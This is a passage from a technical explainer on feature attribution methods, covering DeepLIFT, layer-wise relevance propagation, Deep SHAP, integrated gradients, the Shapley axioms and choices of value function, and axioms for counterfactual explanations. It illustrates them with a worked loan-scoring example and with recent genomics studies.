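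RevealCancel can also give credit to inputs that shouldn't get any. Suppose the earlier neuron with a threshold of 10 receives positive inputs adding up to 12 and negative ones adding up to −5. The total of 7 is below the threshold, so the neuron stays off. Rescale gives every input a contribution of 0, while RevealCancel gives the positive part 1 and the negative part −1, because the positive part alone would have crossed the threshold. If totals below the threshold are just noise, Rescale is the better rule.

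*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) describes both rules, Rescale and RevealCancel, as approximations to SHAP. Rescale calculates the exact Shapley value for the nonlinear function, then passes it back as if everything before that function were independent and linear. RevealCancel does the same for the two groups of inputs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls the resulting estimates biased. More model runs reduce sampling error but not the error built into DeepLIFT's rules.

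### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation also passes credit backwards, but it divides up the score itself instead of the score's difference from a reference. It splits each neuron's credit among its inputs in proportion to weight times activation. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that this method and Rescale both amount to backpropagation with an altered slope at each nonlinear function f. In the table, z is the input to f and z⁰ is the value of z on the reference.

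| Method | Slope at each nonlinear function | Multiply the result by | Credit in the saturated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | f′(z) | x | 0 and 0 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | f(z)/z | x | 0 and 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | [f(z) − f(z⁰)]/(z − z⁰) | x − x⁰ | 0.5 and 0.5 |

For a ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, the same as the ordinary gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation therefore reduces to gradient × input in ReLU networks, as *Not Just a Black Box* had already proved, and has the same saturation fault. Layer-wise relevance propagation matches Rescale with a reference of zero if the network has no biases and f(0) is 0. A sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, fails the second condition because its value at 0 is 0.5. When z is near zero, f(z)/z is therefore very large for a sigmoid, and Ancona and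 colleagues found that the credit concentrated on a few features.

They also found that Rescale usually gives results close to those of integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input. Both their slope formula and DeepLIFT's original rules work poorly on networks that multiply activations together, such as the LSTM, a network for sequences. Their example is max(0, x1 − 1) · max(0, x2). With inputs of 3 and 2 and a reference of 0 for both, the output is 4. Using the ordinary gradient for the product and Rescale for the two ReLUs gives each input a credit of 4, for a total of 8, twice the output. The 2016 preprint contains a rule for products that would give each input 2, but a year later Shrikumar and colleagues still listed recurrent networks as an open question. Transformers also multiply activations and need special propagation rules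 too.

### Choosing the reference and the output

As in the loan example, an input that equals its reference value gets no credit. For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues use an image of zeros as the reference because the background is black. A black reference works less well for photographs. When Chen and colleagues used one to explain a network trained on small colour photographs, dark pixels got little credit, even where they were plainly part of the object.

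DNA has no obvious blank sequence to use as a reference. A network usually reads each position as four numbers, one for each of the bases A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the base that is present. Shrikumar and colleagues fill each position of the reference with the average frequencies of the four bases. They also mention an alternative, which is to shuffle the sequence several times, use each shuffled copy as a reference and average the results. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon*, a 2026 study, explains the choice of a dinucleotide shuffle, which keeps the counts of neighbouring pairs of bases but breaks up longer patterns. The attributions then show which bases matter because of their arrangement, with the overall composition held fixed.

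The attributions also depend on which output is explained. Suppose a network adds two inputs and applies a sigmoid. With a reference of 0 and 0, the output starts at 0.5 and can rise by at most 0.5. If the first input is 100 and the second is 0, the first gets an attribution of 0.5. If both are 100, each gets 0.25. The first input's attribution halves, even though its value is the same, because the two inputs now share a fixed total. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the number that goes into the sigmoid, where the first input gets 100 in both cases.

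The same applies to softmax, which turns a list of numbers, one per class, into probabilities that add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every number leaves the probabilities unchanged, so DeepLIFT subtracts each feature's average contribution across the classes. In a lending model, a refusal threshold of 10% risk becomes about −2.2 on the scale before the sigmoid. The decision stays the same, but an applicant can no longer read the attributions as percentage points of risk.

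### The 2017 experiments

Shrikumar and colleagues first tested DeepLIFT on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a network that was 99.2% accurate. The task was to turn one digit into another, for example an 8 into a 3 or a 6, by erasing pixels. For each pixel, they subtracted its attribution for the target digit from its attribution for the original digit. They erased up to 157 pixels, 20% of the image, starting with the largest differences, and measured how far the log-odds moved towards the target. Over 1,000 images of the original digit, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel moved the log-odds further than the other backpropagation methods did. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, which suggests that saturation and thresholds are rarely a problem on these images.

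This experiment tests whether attributions can guide a change to the input, so it comes close to a counterfactual. But it measured how much the log-odds changed and did not identify the smallest set of pixels that would change the classification.

The second test used simulated DNA. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences 200 bases long and planted up to three copies of the motifs for two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's and a quarter neither. One network was trained on three tasks, which were to detect GATA1, TAL1 and both together. A good explanation should credit the TAL1 motif when the task is to detect TAL1, ignore it when the task is GATA1, and give more credit to stronger matches.

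Gradient × input showed the threshold fault here, as its scores jumped once a match reached a certain strength and differed little among stronger matches. When the task was to detect both motifs, Rescale, integrated gradients and gradient × input sometimes gave TAL1 no positive credit even though it was clearly present. A network that detects both motifs together behaves much like min(i1, i2), so RevealCancel should fix this failure, and it did. The best version used RevealCancel only in the last, fully connected layer and Rescale in the two convolutional layers, which scan the sequence for patterns and often receive noise below their thresholds.

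*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) later tested methods on the same task by comparing their scores with Shapley values estimated from about 800,000 sampling rounds per sequence. The sampling took 45 minutes for 50 sequences. The same mixture of rules came closest to these values among the backpropagation methods, although the paper's own method and sampling were more accurate. These results support using the mixture for this kind of network, but not for every network, since using RevealCancel throughout the network worked better on MNIST.

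### Deep SHAP averages over many references

Lundberg and Lee introduced Deep SHAP in 2017 as a version of DeepLIFT in which the multipliers come from the Shapley values of each small component. As the reference they used the average input. Chen and colleagues corrected this two years later: the right procedure is to explain the output against each reference separately and then average the attributions,

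φ(x) = (1/|D|) Σ φ(x, b), summed over the references b in the set D

In the saturated network, using the average input as the reference gives a different result from averaging the attributions over separate references. Suppose the population consists of two equally common inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and we want to explain the output for (1, 1). The average input, (0.5, 0.5), already gives an output of 1, so both inputs get 0. If we use the two references separately, (0, 0) gives each input 0.5 and (1, 1) gives each 0. The average is 0.25 each, or 0.5 in total, which is the gap between the output of 1 and the average output of 0.5. Chen and colleagues prove that this averaging gives the correct SHAP values if the attributions for each reference are exact Shapley values. DeepLIFT's usually aren't, so Deep SHAP is an approximation.

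With 1,000 random training images as references, the dark parts of the photographs received credit. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, then explained one prediction using different sets of references. Their network estimated a 74-year-old man's risk of dying within fifteen years. When the references came from the general population, his age and sex accounted for much of the result. When they were other older men, his sex no longer counted, his age counted for less, and his physical activity counted for much more.

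One recommendation is to choose comparison groups by features that people can't change, such as age and sex, so that the explanation focuses on the other features. This makes sense for a doctor advising a patient, but in lending it could hide discrimination. If a bank compared women only with other women, sex would get an attribution of 0, even if the model gave women worse scores.

The 2021 version also passes credit between models, including tree ensembles. A bank's model may use a credit score that another company calculates with its own secret model. Suppose the explanation of the bank's model attributes 4 points to that credit score, and missed payments account for three quarters of the gap between the applicant's credit score and the reference's. Missed payments then get 3 of the 4 points. Each firm needs to share attributions but not its model. Kernel SHAP can't explain such a chain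 unless someone has access to every model in it.

### DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP in genomics today

Genomics researchers still use DeepLIFT. Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2026), in *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, used it to find which DNA patterns make the genome accessible to proteins in different kinds of fetal cell. They trained convolutional networks to predict accessibility from stretches of 2,114 bases and kept 945 networks, five for each of 189 cell types. DeepLIFT scored every base, and other software grouped the high-scoring stretches into recurring patterns. This produced a catalogue of 508 motifs, 97% of which increase the predicted accessibility.

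Liu and colleagues also used attributions and altered inputs to check each other. To test whether two motifs reinforce each other, they inserted both into 100 background sequences, ran the networks again, and used DeepLIFT to find which bases were responsible for the change. For 18 of the 138 pairs, DeepLIFT credited bases other than the inserted ones, so they drew no conclusion about those pairs. With the altered sequences alone, they would have seen an effect but not known that it came from other bases.

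Liu and colleagues also used "hypothetical" DeepLIFT scores, which estimate what each of the three absent bases would have contributed at a position, to pick neutral replacement bases for erasing a motif. These scores reuse the multipliers from the actual sequence and don't involve running the model on the changed one, so they aren't true counterfactuals.

Recent papers use different references. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements*, from January 2025, and the MORC3 study both average over 20 shuffled copies. *EssTFNet*, a 2026 model that predicts which human genes are essential, still uses background base frequencies, as in 2017. *Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases*, published in October 2026, chose DeepLIFT over SHAP because it needed much less memory. Its reference was the average value of each genetic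 variant.

Most DeepLIFT implementations keep a list of nonlinear operations and alter the gradient only for those. If a network contains a nonlinear operation that isn't on the list, the program treats it as linear and silently returns plausible but incorrect attributions. Schreiber (2026) points out in *Tangermeme*, a paper on a software package for genomic models, that this error can be exposed by checking completeness, meaning whether the attributions add up to the required total. In tangermeme's worked guide, *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, the attributions for one network missed that total by between 0.66 and 1.40 across 20 references. Registering the missing operation reduced the error to about one ten-millionth. The check takes little compute and is worth running every time, although it can't detect credit that adds up correctly but goes to the wrong bases.

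*Position* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) looked for that second kind of error by comparing DeepLIFT with four other methods on three large DNA models, using five transcription factors with known binding sites. The methods ranked the bases very differently, with an average rank correlation below 0.4 between any two. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had the most similar lists of the 20 most important positions, with an overlap score of 0.494. Zhou and colleagues read this as agreement on fewer than half of the positions, but their score divides the shared positions by all the positions on either list, so 0.494 means the two lists share about 13 of 20.

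They also masked the top-ranked bases one after another and tracked how the prediction fell. For the transcription factor CTCF on one of the models, DeepLIFT was among the two weakest methods. The strongest was in silico mutagenesis, which changes one base at a time and records the effect. It has an advantage in this test because it ranks bases by nearly the same operation. DNABERT-2, another of the three models, is a transformer, and DeepLIFT's original rules do not properly handle the multiplications inside it. The audit is therefore weaker evidence about how DeepLIFT performs on the convolutional networks that Liu and colleagues used.

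All five methods located the binding sites of CTCF reasonably well but almost always missed those of two other factors, SP1 and TBP. The explanations may still be correct, because SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a model can predict well from the overall mix of bases without recognising the site. A correct attribution would then spread credit over the whole region. A researcher who looks only at the highlighted bases can't tell this apart from a failure of the method. Comparing methods might help, but 86% of the 3,575 genomics papers that Zhou and colleagues surveyed used a single explanation method.

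## Do the axioms single out one method?

The attributions of 6, 6 and 10 for the refused applicant add up to 22, but so do many other sets of numbers. The usual argument for the Shapley values is that they are the only division of credit that satisfies a set of axioms, which are properties a reasonable division should have. The proof is sound, but it takes the value function as given, and researchers still disagree about which one to use.

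### Seven axioms

In the table, N is the full set of features, S is any set that leaves out feature i (and feature j, where it appears), x′ is the baseline, and f and g are models.

| Axiom | In symbols | Why we might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Σ φi = v(N) − v(∅) | The attributions account for the whole gap |
| Dummy | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φi = 0 | A feature that never changes the score deserves no credit |
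| Symmetry | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S, then φi = φj | Features with the same role deserve the same credit |
| Linearity | φi(a·v + b·w) = a·φi(v) + b·φi(w) | If a score averages several models, its explanation should average theirs |
| Consistency | If v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every S, then φi(v′) ≥ φi(v) | A feature should not lose credit when the model relies on it more |
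| Missingness | If xi = x′i, then φi = 0 | A feature that has its baseline value cannot explain a difference from the baseline |
| Implementation invariance | If f(x) = g(x) for every x, then φi(f) = φi(g) | The explanation should depend on what the model computes, not on how someone programmed it |

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) justifies linearity with the example of models that vote, where a feature's attribution should be the weighted sum of its attributions in the individual models. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that without implementation invariance, attributions may carry information about a network's architecture. All six methods that Lundberg and Lee unified satisfy missingness, so this axiom does little to distinguish between the methods.

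### Why only the Shapley values satisfy them

Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one rule satisfies completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity for every value function. The proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, breaks a value function into simple pieces. Each piece equals 1 if every feature in some set T is present, and 0 otherwise. Features outside T never affect the piece's value, so the dummy axiom gives them 0. Features inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry and completeness give each of them 1/|T|. Every value function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such pieces in exactly one way, so linearity determines its attributions from those of the pieces.

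The loan rule already has this form, and we can read off the Shapley values without going through the joining orders:

| Piece of the score | High debt | Missed payments | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10·A1·A3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10·A2·A3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 10 |

Young showed in 1985 that consistency can replace both linearity and the dummy axiom. If a feature adds the same amounts under two rules, applying consistency in both directions shows that it gets the same attribution under both. High debt adds the same amounts under the loan rule as under the shorter rule A1 + 10·A1·A3. Missed payments add nothing under the shorter rule, just as under a rule that always returns 0, so they get 0. The short credit history adds the same amounts as under 10·A1·A3 alone, where it gets half of the 10 points. The shorter rule gives 11 points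 in total, so high debt gets the remaining 6, and it gets 6 under the loan rule too.

Lundberg and Lee's version of the theorem uses completeness, missingness and consistency. They claimed that symmetry, which Young's theorem also requires, was redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) showed that it is not. If we pick a single joining order and give each feature whatever it adds in that order, the result satisfies all three axioms. With the order debt, history, payments, high debt gets 1, the short credit history gets 10 and missed payments get 11. Debt and missed payments have identical roles in the loan rule, so nothing justifies the difference, and we need symmetry to exclude it.

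Linearity is harder to defend. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, because the sum of two games has no obvious meaning. Without linearity, we could divide the total equally among all the features that matter, giving each piece of evidence 7⅓ points. This would be a poor explanation of a model that adds up its features, since a feature with a large weight would get no more than one with a tiny weight. Linearity is a natural requirement for such a model, but less obviously so for one like the loan rule, where most of the score comes from combinations of features.

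### DeepLIFT depends on how the network is written

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan showed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that most attribution methods of the time violated basic axioms. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation violate implementation invariance. We can see this for DeepLIFT by writing one function as two different networks:

y = max(0, x1 − x2 − 1)

y = max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − x2)

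The two networks give the same output as long as neither input is negative. With x1 = 3, x2 = 1 and a reference of 0 for both inputs, the output rises from 0 to 1. In the first network, the number inside the ReLU rises from −1 to 1, so the Rescale multiplier is 0.5 and the attributions to x1 and x2 are 1.5 and −0.5. In the second, the inner ReLU's output rises from 0 to 2 and the outer ReLU has a multiplier of 1, so the attributions are 2 and −1. The Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

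The dummy axiom fails too. If we subtract the second network from the first, the combined network always outputs 0, so neither input matters. DeepLIFT nevertheless gives x1 an attribution of −0.5 and x2 an attribution of 0.5. (Sarpong and Commey list the Rescale rule as implementation invariant in one of their tables, but these networks are a counterexample.)

Deep SHAP also violates implementation invariance, because it applies Shapley's rule to one component at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi use the product x1·x2·x3, with every input equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. Deep SHAP gives attributions of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies x1 by x2 first, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies x2 by x3 first. Both results violate symmetry, and the Shapley values for the whole product are 1/3 each. The weighted walk in the original TreeSHAP violates implementation invariance too.

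This matters most when people compare models. Two lenders could give every applicant the same score and still send out different explanations. It matters less to a researcher studying a single fixed network, as in the genomics work, though even there a feature with no effect can receive credit.

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced integrated gradients to satisfy the axioms that earlier methods violated. The method moves the input in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradient along the way:

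IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα, with α running from 0 to 1

The gradient depends only on the function, so implementation invariance holds. Completeness holds because adding up the changes along any path gives the total change from one end to the other. Software approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 steps.

For f = x1·x2², with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), x1 and x2 both equal α on the straight line from the baseline to the input, where α runs from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to x1 is x2² = α², which averages 1/3. The slope with respect to x2 is 2·x1·x2 = 2α², which averages 2/3. Integrated gradients therefore gives 1/3 and 2/3. The Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, because f is 0 when either input is at its baseline.

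Integrated gradients gives equal credit to each of the three factors in x1·x2², which are x1, x2 and x2. Shapley's rule instead switches x2 on all at once and ignores how the function behaves in between. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a general connection between the two methods. If we cut every feature into small steps and treat each step as a separate player, the sum of the Shapley values for a feature's steps approaches its integrated gradients attribution as the steps get smaller.

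Both methods satisfy completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity. These axioms single out one method for a game in which each player is either present or absent, but infinitely many methods satisfy them when features are continuous. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore add affine scale invariance, which requires that a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, not change the attributions. Both methods satisfy this axiom too, so the choice between them depends on one further axiom.

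The further axiom for Shapley values with a single baseline is demand monotonicity: if raising a feature can never lower the score, raising it must not lower that feature's attribution. Integrated gradients violates this axiom when the score is the smaller of two features. With feature values of 2 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both, it attributes 2 to the first feature and 0 to the second. If the first feature rises to 5, the score rises from 2 to 3, but the first feature's attribution falls from 2 to 0. Its Shapley value rises from 1 to 1.5.

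For integrated gradients, the further axiom is proportionality, which requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the model uses only their total and the baseline is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example (x1 + x2)³ with inputs of 5 and 1. Integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. If the inputs were two debts and the lender cared only about their total, integrated gradients would give each pound of debt the same attribution, but Shapley values would not.

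Both axioms sound fair, and the theorems give no reason to prefer either, so the choice may depend on practical considerations. Integrated gradients needs a gradient, so it cannot explain tree ensembles. For an image with a black baseline, integrated gradients runs the model on dimmed copies of the image, whereas Shapley's rule runs it on copies with some pixels replaced by black.

The table compares four methods, all with a single baseline. A "no" means that at least one counterexample exists.

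| Method | Completeness | Dummy | Symmetry | Linearity | Consistency | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP | yes | no | no | yes, if the networks are joined only by adding their outputs | no | no |
| Gradient × input | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

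Integrated gradients fails consistency. The functions x1·x2 and x1·x2² agree whenever both inputs are 0 or 1, so each feature adds the same amounts under both, and consistency requires the same attributions. But integrated gradients gives 1/2 and 1/2 for the first function and 1/3 and 2/3 for the second.

The two methods often agree. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, proved that they match whenever the function, rescaled so that each feature runs from 0 to 1, is a sum of terms that each apply the same function to several features separately and multiply the results. The loan rule has this form, so integrated gradients also gives 6, 6 and 10. The function x1·x2² does not, because it squares only one of its inputs.

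### The theorem needs a value function

Shapley's theorem turns a value function into attributions, but it does not specify how to turn a model into a value function. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the uniqueness result is therefore meaningless as a reason to choose one explanation method. They compare several ways to fill in the missing features, including a single baseline, an average over many baselines, and the conditional expectation that Lundberg and Lee used to define SHAP.

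Their clearest example has two features, x and y, and a model that outputs y² and ignores x. Almost all the records are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, so the average score is about 2.5. We want to explain the score of 25 for a very rare record, (5, 5). The table uses (1, 1) as the single baseline.

| How we fill in missing features | v(S) | Credit for x | Credit for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | f(xS, x′ for the rest) | 0 | 24 |
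| Average over baselines | E[ f(xS, X for the rest) ] | 0 | 22.5 |
| Conditional expectation | E[ f(X) given XS = xS ] | 11.25 | 11.25 |

In the last row, the unused feature gets half of the 22.5 points. If we learn first that x is 5, only the rare record fits, so the expected score rises to 25 before we know y. If we learn y first, the expected score also rises to 25, and x adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 11.25 points.

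The axioms all hold for the value function, where x does make a difference. But the model ignores x, and most readers would expect the dummy axiom to apply to the model. Even if a bank kept its promise not to use a certain feature, a conditional attribution could suggest that the bank had used it.

Conditional attributions can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose a model outputs 100x + y, and the records (x, y) are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), each equally common. The attribution to y is about +16.1 for (1, 0) and about −7.9 for (1, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 therefore adds 1 to the output but changes y's attribution from positive to negative. This happens because x is always 1 when y is 0, and x = 1 adds 100 to the output.

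Sundararajan and Najmi say that conditional attributions also violate linearity, but their example changes the list of features partway through. They add a model that outputs x to the model y², and explain each model with only the feature it uses. If we keep both features throughout, y gets 11.25 from the y² model and 2 from the x model. These add up to the 13.25 it gets from the combined model, so linearity holds. The problem is again that an unused feature receives credit.

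They found the same thing with real data. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used only three of the ten available features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The other seven had no effect on its output and got zero attribution with a single baseline, but all seven got non-zero conditional attributions.

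Part of this result arises because Sundararajan and Najmi estimated the conditional expectation by averaging over training records with exactly the same values. Continuous measurements rarely match exactly. If all of a patient's values are unique, the first feature we learn always identifies the patient, and all ten features get equal attributions whatever the model does. A tiny amount of random noise in the data is enough to cause this. They also tried averaging over patients with similar values, which helped, but the attributions then depended on how similar the patients had to be. A better estimate would remove the artificial equality, but a feature the model doesn't use would still get some credit if it were correlated with one the model does use.

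### Which value function should we use?

Researchers often call the average over baselines interventional, because it sets the missing features to new values regardless of the known ones. If the features are independent, this average equals the conditional expectation. In lending, the two can differ because income, debt and credit history are related.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional average for almost all purposes. As Sarpong and Commey summarise their argument, the conditional average confuses association with causation. A model is a mechanism whose inputs we can set freely. Setting x to another value never changes the output of the model y², so x should receive zero attribution.

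Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite side. Filling in missing features without regard to the known ones can create people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of credit history. The training data contains no such person, so the model's score for them may be unreliable, but that score still affects the attributions for real applicants. Kumar and colleagues give an example where impossible inputs are almost unavoidable. Their data set has features X1, X2 and X3 = X1·X2, so changing X3 alone produces an input that violates the equation.

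Someone could also exploit this weakness. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real people's data but not on the unrealistic inputs that Kernel SHAP creates, so the resulting attributions made the models look fair. The attack works because Kernel SHAP draws the missing features independently of the known ones.

Frye and colleagues try to keep the inputs realistic by training a second neural network to predict the model's score from incomplete records. Hama and colleagues object that this explains one black box with another. They prefer cohort Shapley, which averages the scores of actual people who resemble the applicant on the known features. It needs only a list of people and their scores, so researchers can apply it to a secret model such as COMPAS, which predicts whether offenders will reoffend. The user still has to decide how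 close two values must be to count as similar.

Hama and colleagues consider it useful in fairness work to credit features a model doesn't use. A lender that never records applicants' race may still treat races differently by using their neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining. An interventional attribution would give race 0, while a conditional attribution could reveal the connection. But an auditor could not tell from the conditional attribution whether the model used race directly or used something correlated with it.

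Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe the choice as being true to the model or true to the data. This seems the best way to understand the disagreement, because the two sides are answering different questions. Shapley values computed with the interventional average show which inputs the program responds to, while those computed with the conditional expectation show which facts about a person carry information about their score. Readers can't tell from an attribution alone which question it answers, so Sarpong and Commey ask authors to name the value function whenever they report Shapley values.

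Heskes and colleagues (2020) offer a third option that uses a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which others. They calculate the expected score after setting the known features to the applicant's values and letting the other features change as a result. In the y² example, if x causes y, setting x to 5 also makes y equal 5, and x gets 11.25. If y causes x, changing x does nothing to y, and x gets 0. The data are the same in both cases, so the answer depends on causal knowledge that a lender may not have.

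### Kumar and colleagues' wider objection

Kumar and colleagues doubt that any of these value functions makes Shapley values suitable as a general measure of importance. One of their arguments concerns duplicate features. Suppose the score is A·B, where each feature is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and we explain the score when both are 1. Knowing only one feature leaves the expected score at 0, and knowing both raises it to 1, so each gets 1/2. Now add a feature C that is an exact copy of B, as monthly income is of annual income. With the conditional expectation, A gets 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. Every prediction is the same, but the information in B now gets 1/3 in total instead of 1/2, so two auditors who listed the features differently would report different results.

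Frye and colleagues partly solve this by using only joining orders in which causes come before their effects, which gives up symmetry. If B causes C, the copy, C, now gets 0. But if every permitted order counts equally, the copy still affects the other attributions, contrary to what Kumar and colleagues say. B comes before C in three orders, and A completes the pair in two of them, so A still gets 2/3.

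Kumar and colleagues also argue that Shapley values can be uninformative even when features are independent. If a score is the product of several independent features that each average 0, every feature gets an equal share, whether its value is 0.1 or 10. This is a reasonable way to share credit, since losing any one feature would reduce the expected product to 0, but it does little to help someone decide which feature to change. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the same equal split, so the problem is not specific to Shapley values.

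Their simplest example has one feature and the score 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average score is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so the attribution for x is +2. The person might conclude that a higher x would raise their score further, but 2 is already the maximum. (Bilodeau and colleagues later proved a general result about how little completeness and linearity reveal about a model's local behaviour.)

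Kumar and colleagues also question the comparison with an average score, because there may be no real person with that score. A lender can make the comparison meaningful by using a real baseline, such as accepted applicants, but each Shapley value still averages the effects of many partial changes and does not correspond to any one action. The criticism is stronger against people who use attributions as advice than against those who only want to divide a known difference between two scores.

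### Axioms for counterfactual explanations

In 2026, Amgoud and Cooper applied the axiomatic approach to counterfactuals. They propose nine axioms for an explainer, a procedure that returns a set of counterfactual explanations for each decision. Three are general:

- Success: every decision has at least one explanation.
- Non-Triviality: no explanation is empty.
- Equivalence: applicants with the same decision get the same explanations.

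Three suit explanations of the form "if it were not the case that E":

- Feasibility: E is part of the applicant's own record.
- Coreness: E contains only values shared by everyone who received the same decision.
- Sceptical Validity: changing every value in E, to anything else, changes this applicant's decision.

The last three suit the form "if it were the case that E":

- Novelty: E contains only values that the applicant doesn't already have.
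- Strong Validity: nobody with the values in E gets the original decision.
- Weak Validity: giving this applicant the values in E changes the decision.

No explainer can satisfy all nine axioms. Amgoud and Cooper identify seven incompatible combinations, and the loan rule illustrates two of them. Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness conflict because the refused applicants have no value in common, which leaves nothing to put in the explanation. Success, Novelty and Strong Validity also conflict. For an applicant with a score of 1 whose only problem is high debt, removing the debt would be enough for approval. But other people without high debt are refused because of missed payments, so an explanation that covers everyone would have to include having no missed payments, which is already true of this applicant.

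They then prove that certain small sets of axioms each define one of five types of counterfactual. For the applicant with only high debt, the shortest explanation of each type is as follows.

| Type | Axioms that define it | Shortest explanation of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Coreness, Non-Triviality | none exists |
| Local necessary reason | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | high debt |
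| Global sufficient reason | Strong Validity | no high debt and no missed payments |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | Novelty, Strong Validity | none exists |
| Credulous sufficient reason | Novelty, Weak Validity | no high debt |

The credulous type is the weak version that nearly all existing methods produce. It always exists if every feature is free to change. These methods differ in how they rank candidates, for example by number of changes or by distance. Amgoud and Cooper suggest that when necessary reasons exist, people will generally find them easier to use, because one short statement covers every alternative value.

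The attribution axioms yield a single answer only after someone has chosen a value function, and a reader who sees only the numbers cannot tell which one was chosen. The axioms for counterfactuals are incompatible, so designers must decide openly which guarantees to give up.

All three validity axioms concern whether the decision changes, while the attribution axioms concern only the score. If the lender refused only applicants with scores of 20 or more, the applicant with all three pieces of evidence would still have attributions of 6, 6 and 10, but removing any one piece would now be enough to get the applicant accepted.

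## Can different decision rules receive the same attributions?

Different decision rules can receive the same attributions, even when an applicant would have to change different things to be accepted under each rule. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show this with three small examples and with real loan data.

Their first example is the loan rule, under which the short credit history has the largest attribution but never affects the decision.

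One remedy is to explain the decision instead of the score. We count a refusal as 1 and an acceptance as 0, and calculate Shapley values for that number. The short credit history now gets 0, while high debt and missed payments get 0.5 each. The 0 is correct because credit history is irrelevant to the decision, but other decision rules produce the same three values.

### Three rules with attributions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0

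Under the original loan rule, the lender refuses anyone with high debt or missed payments, so we can call it the "or" rule. A more lenient lender might refuse only applicants who have both (the "and" rule). Fernández-Loría and colleagues add a stranger rule, again with refusal at a score of 1 or more:

score = A1 + A2 − 2·A1·A2 − A1·A3 − A2·A3 + 3·A1·A2·A3

Under this "three-way" rule, the lender refuses applicants who have only high debt, only missed payments, or all three problems, and accepts everyone else. The table shows what each rule means for the applicant with all three.

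| Rule | Attributions for the refusal | Changes that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| "Or" | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | removing both the debt and the missed payments |
| "And" | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | removing either the debt or the missed payments |
| Three-way | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | removing any one of the three |

An applicant who sees only the attributions can't tell whether paying off the debt would be enough. Other rules fit the attributions too. If the lender accepts the applicant with none of the three problems and refuses the one with all three, there are 64 ways to decide about the other six applicants, and six of the 64 resulting rules give attributions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

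Under the three-way rule, the short credit history gets 0 because its effects cancel:

| Joining order | Decision before and after the short credit history joins | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| debt, payments, history | accept, then refuse | +1 |
| payments, debt, history | accept, then refuse | +1 |
| debt, history, payments | refuse, then accept | −1 |
| payments, history, debt | refuse, then accept | −1 |
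| history, debt, payments | accept, then accept | 0 |
| history, payments, debt | accept, then accept | 0 |

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives further functions in which a relevant feature gets 0 while an irrelevant one does not.

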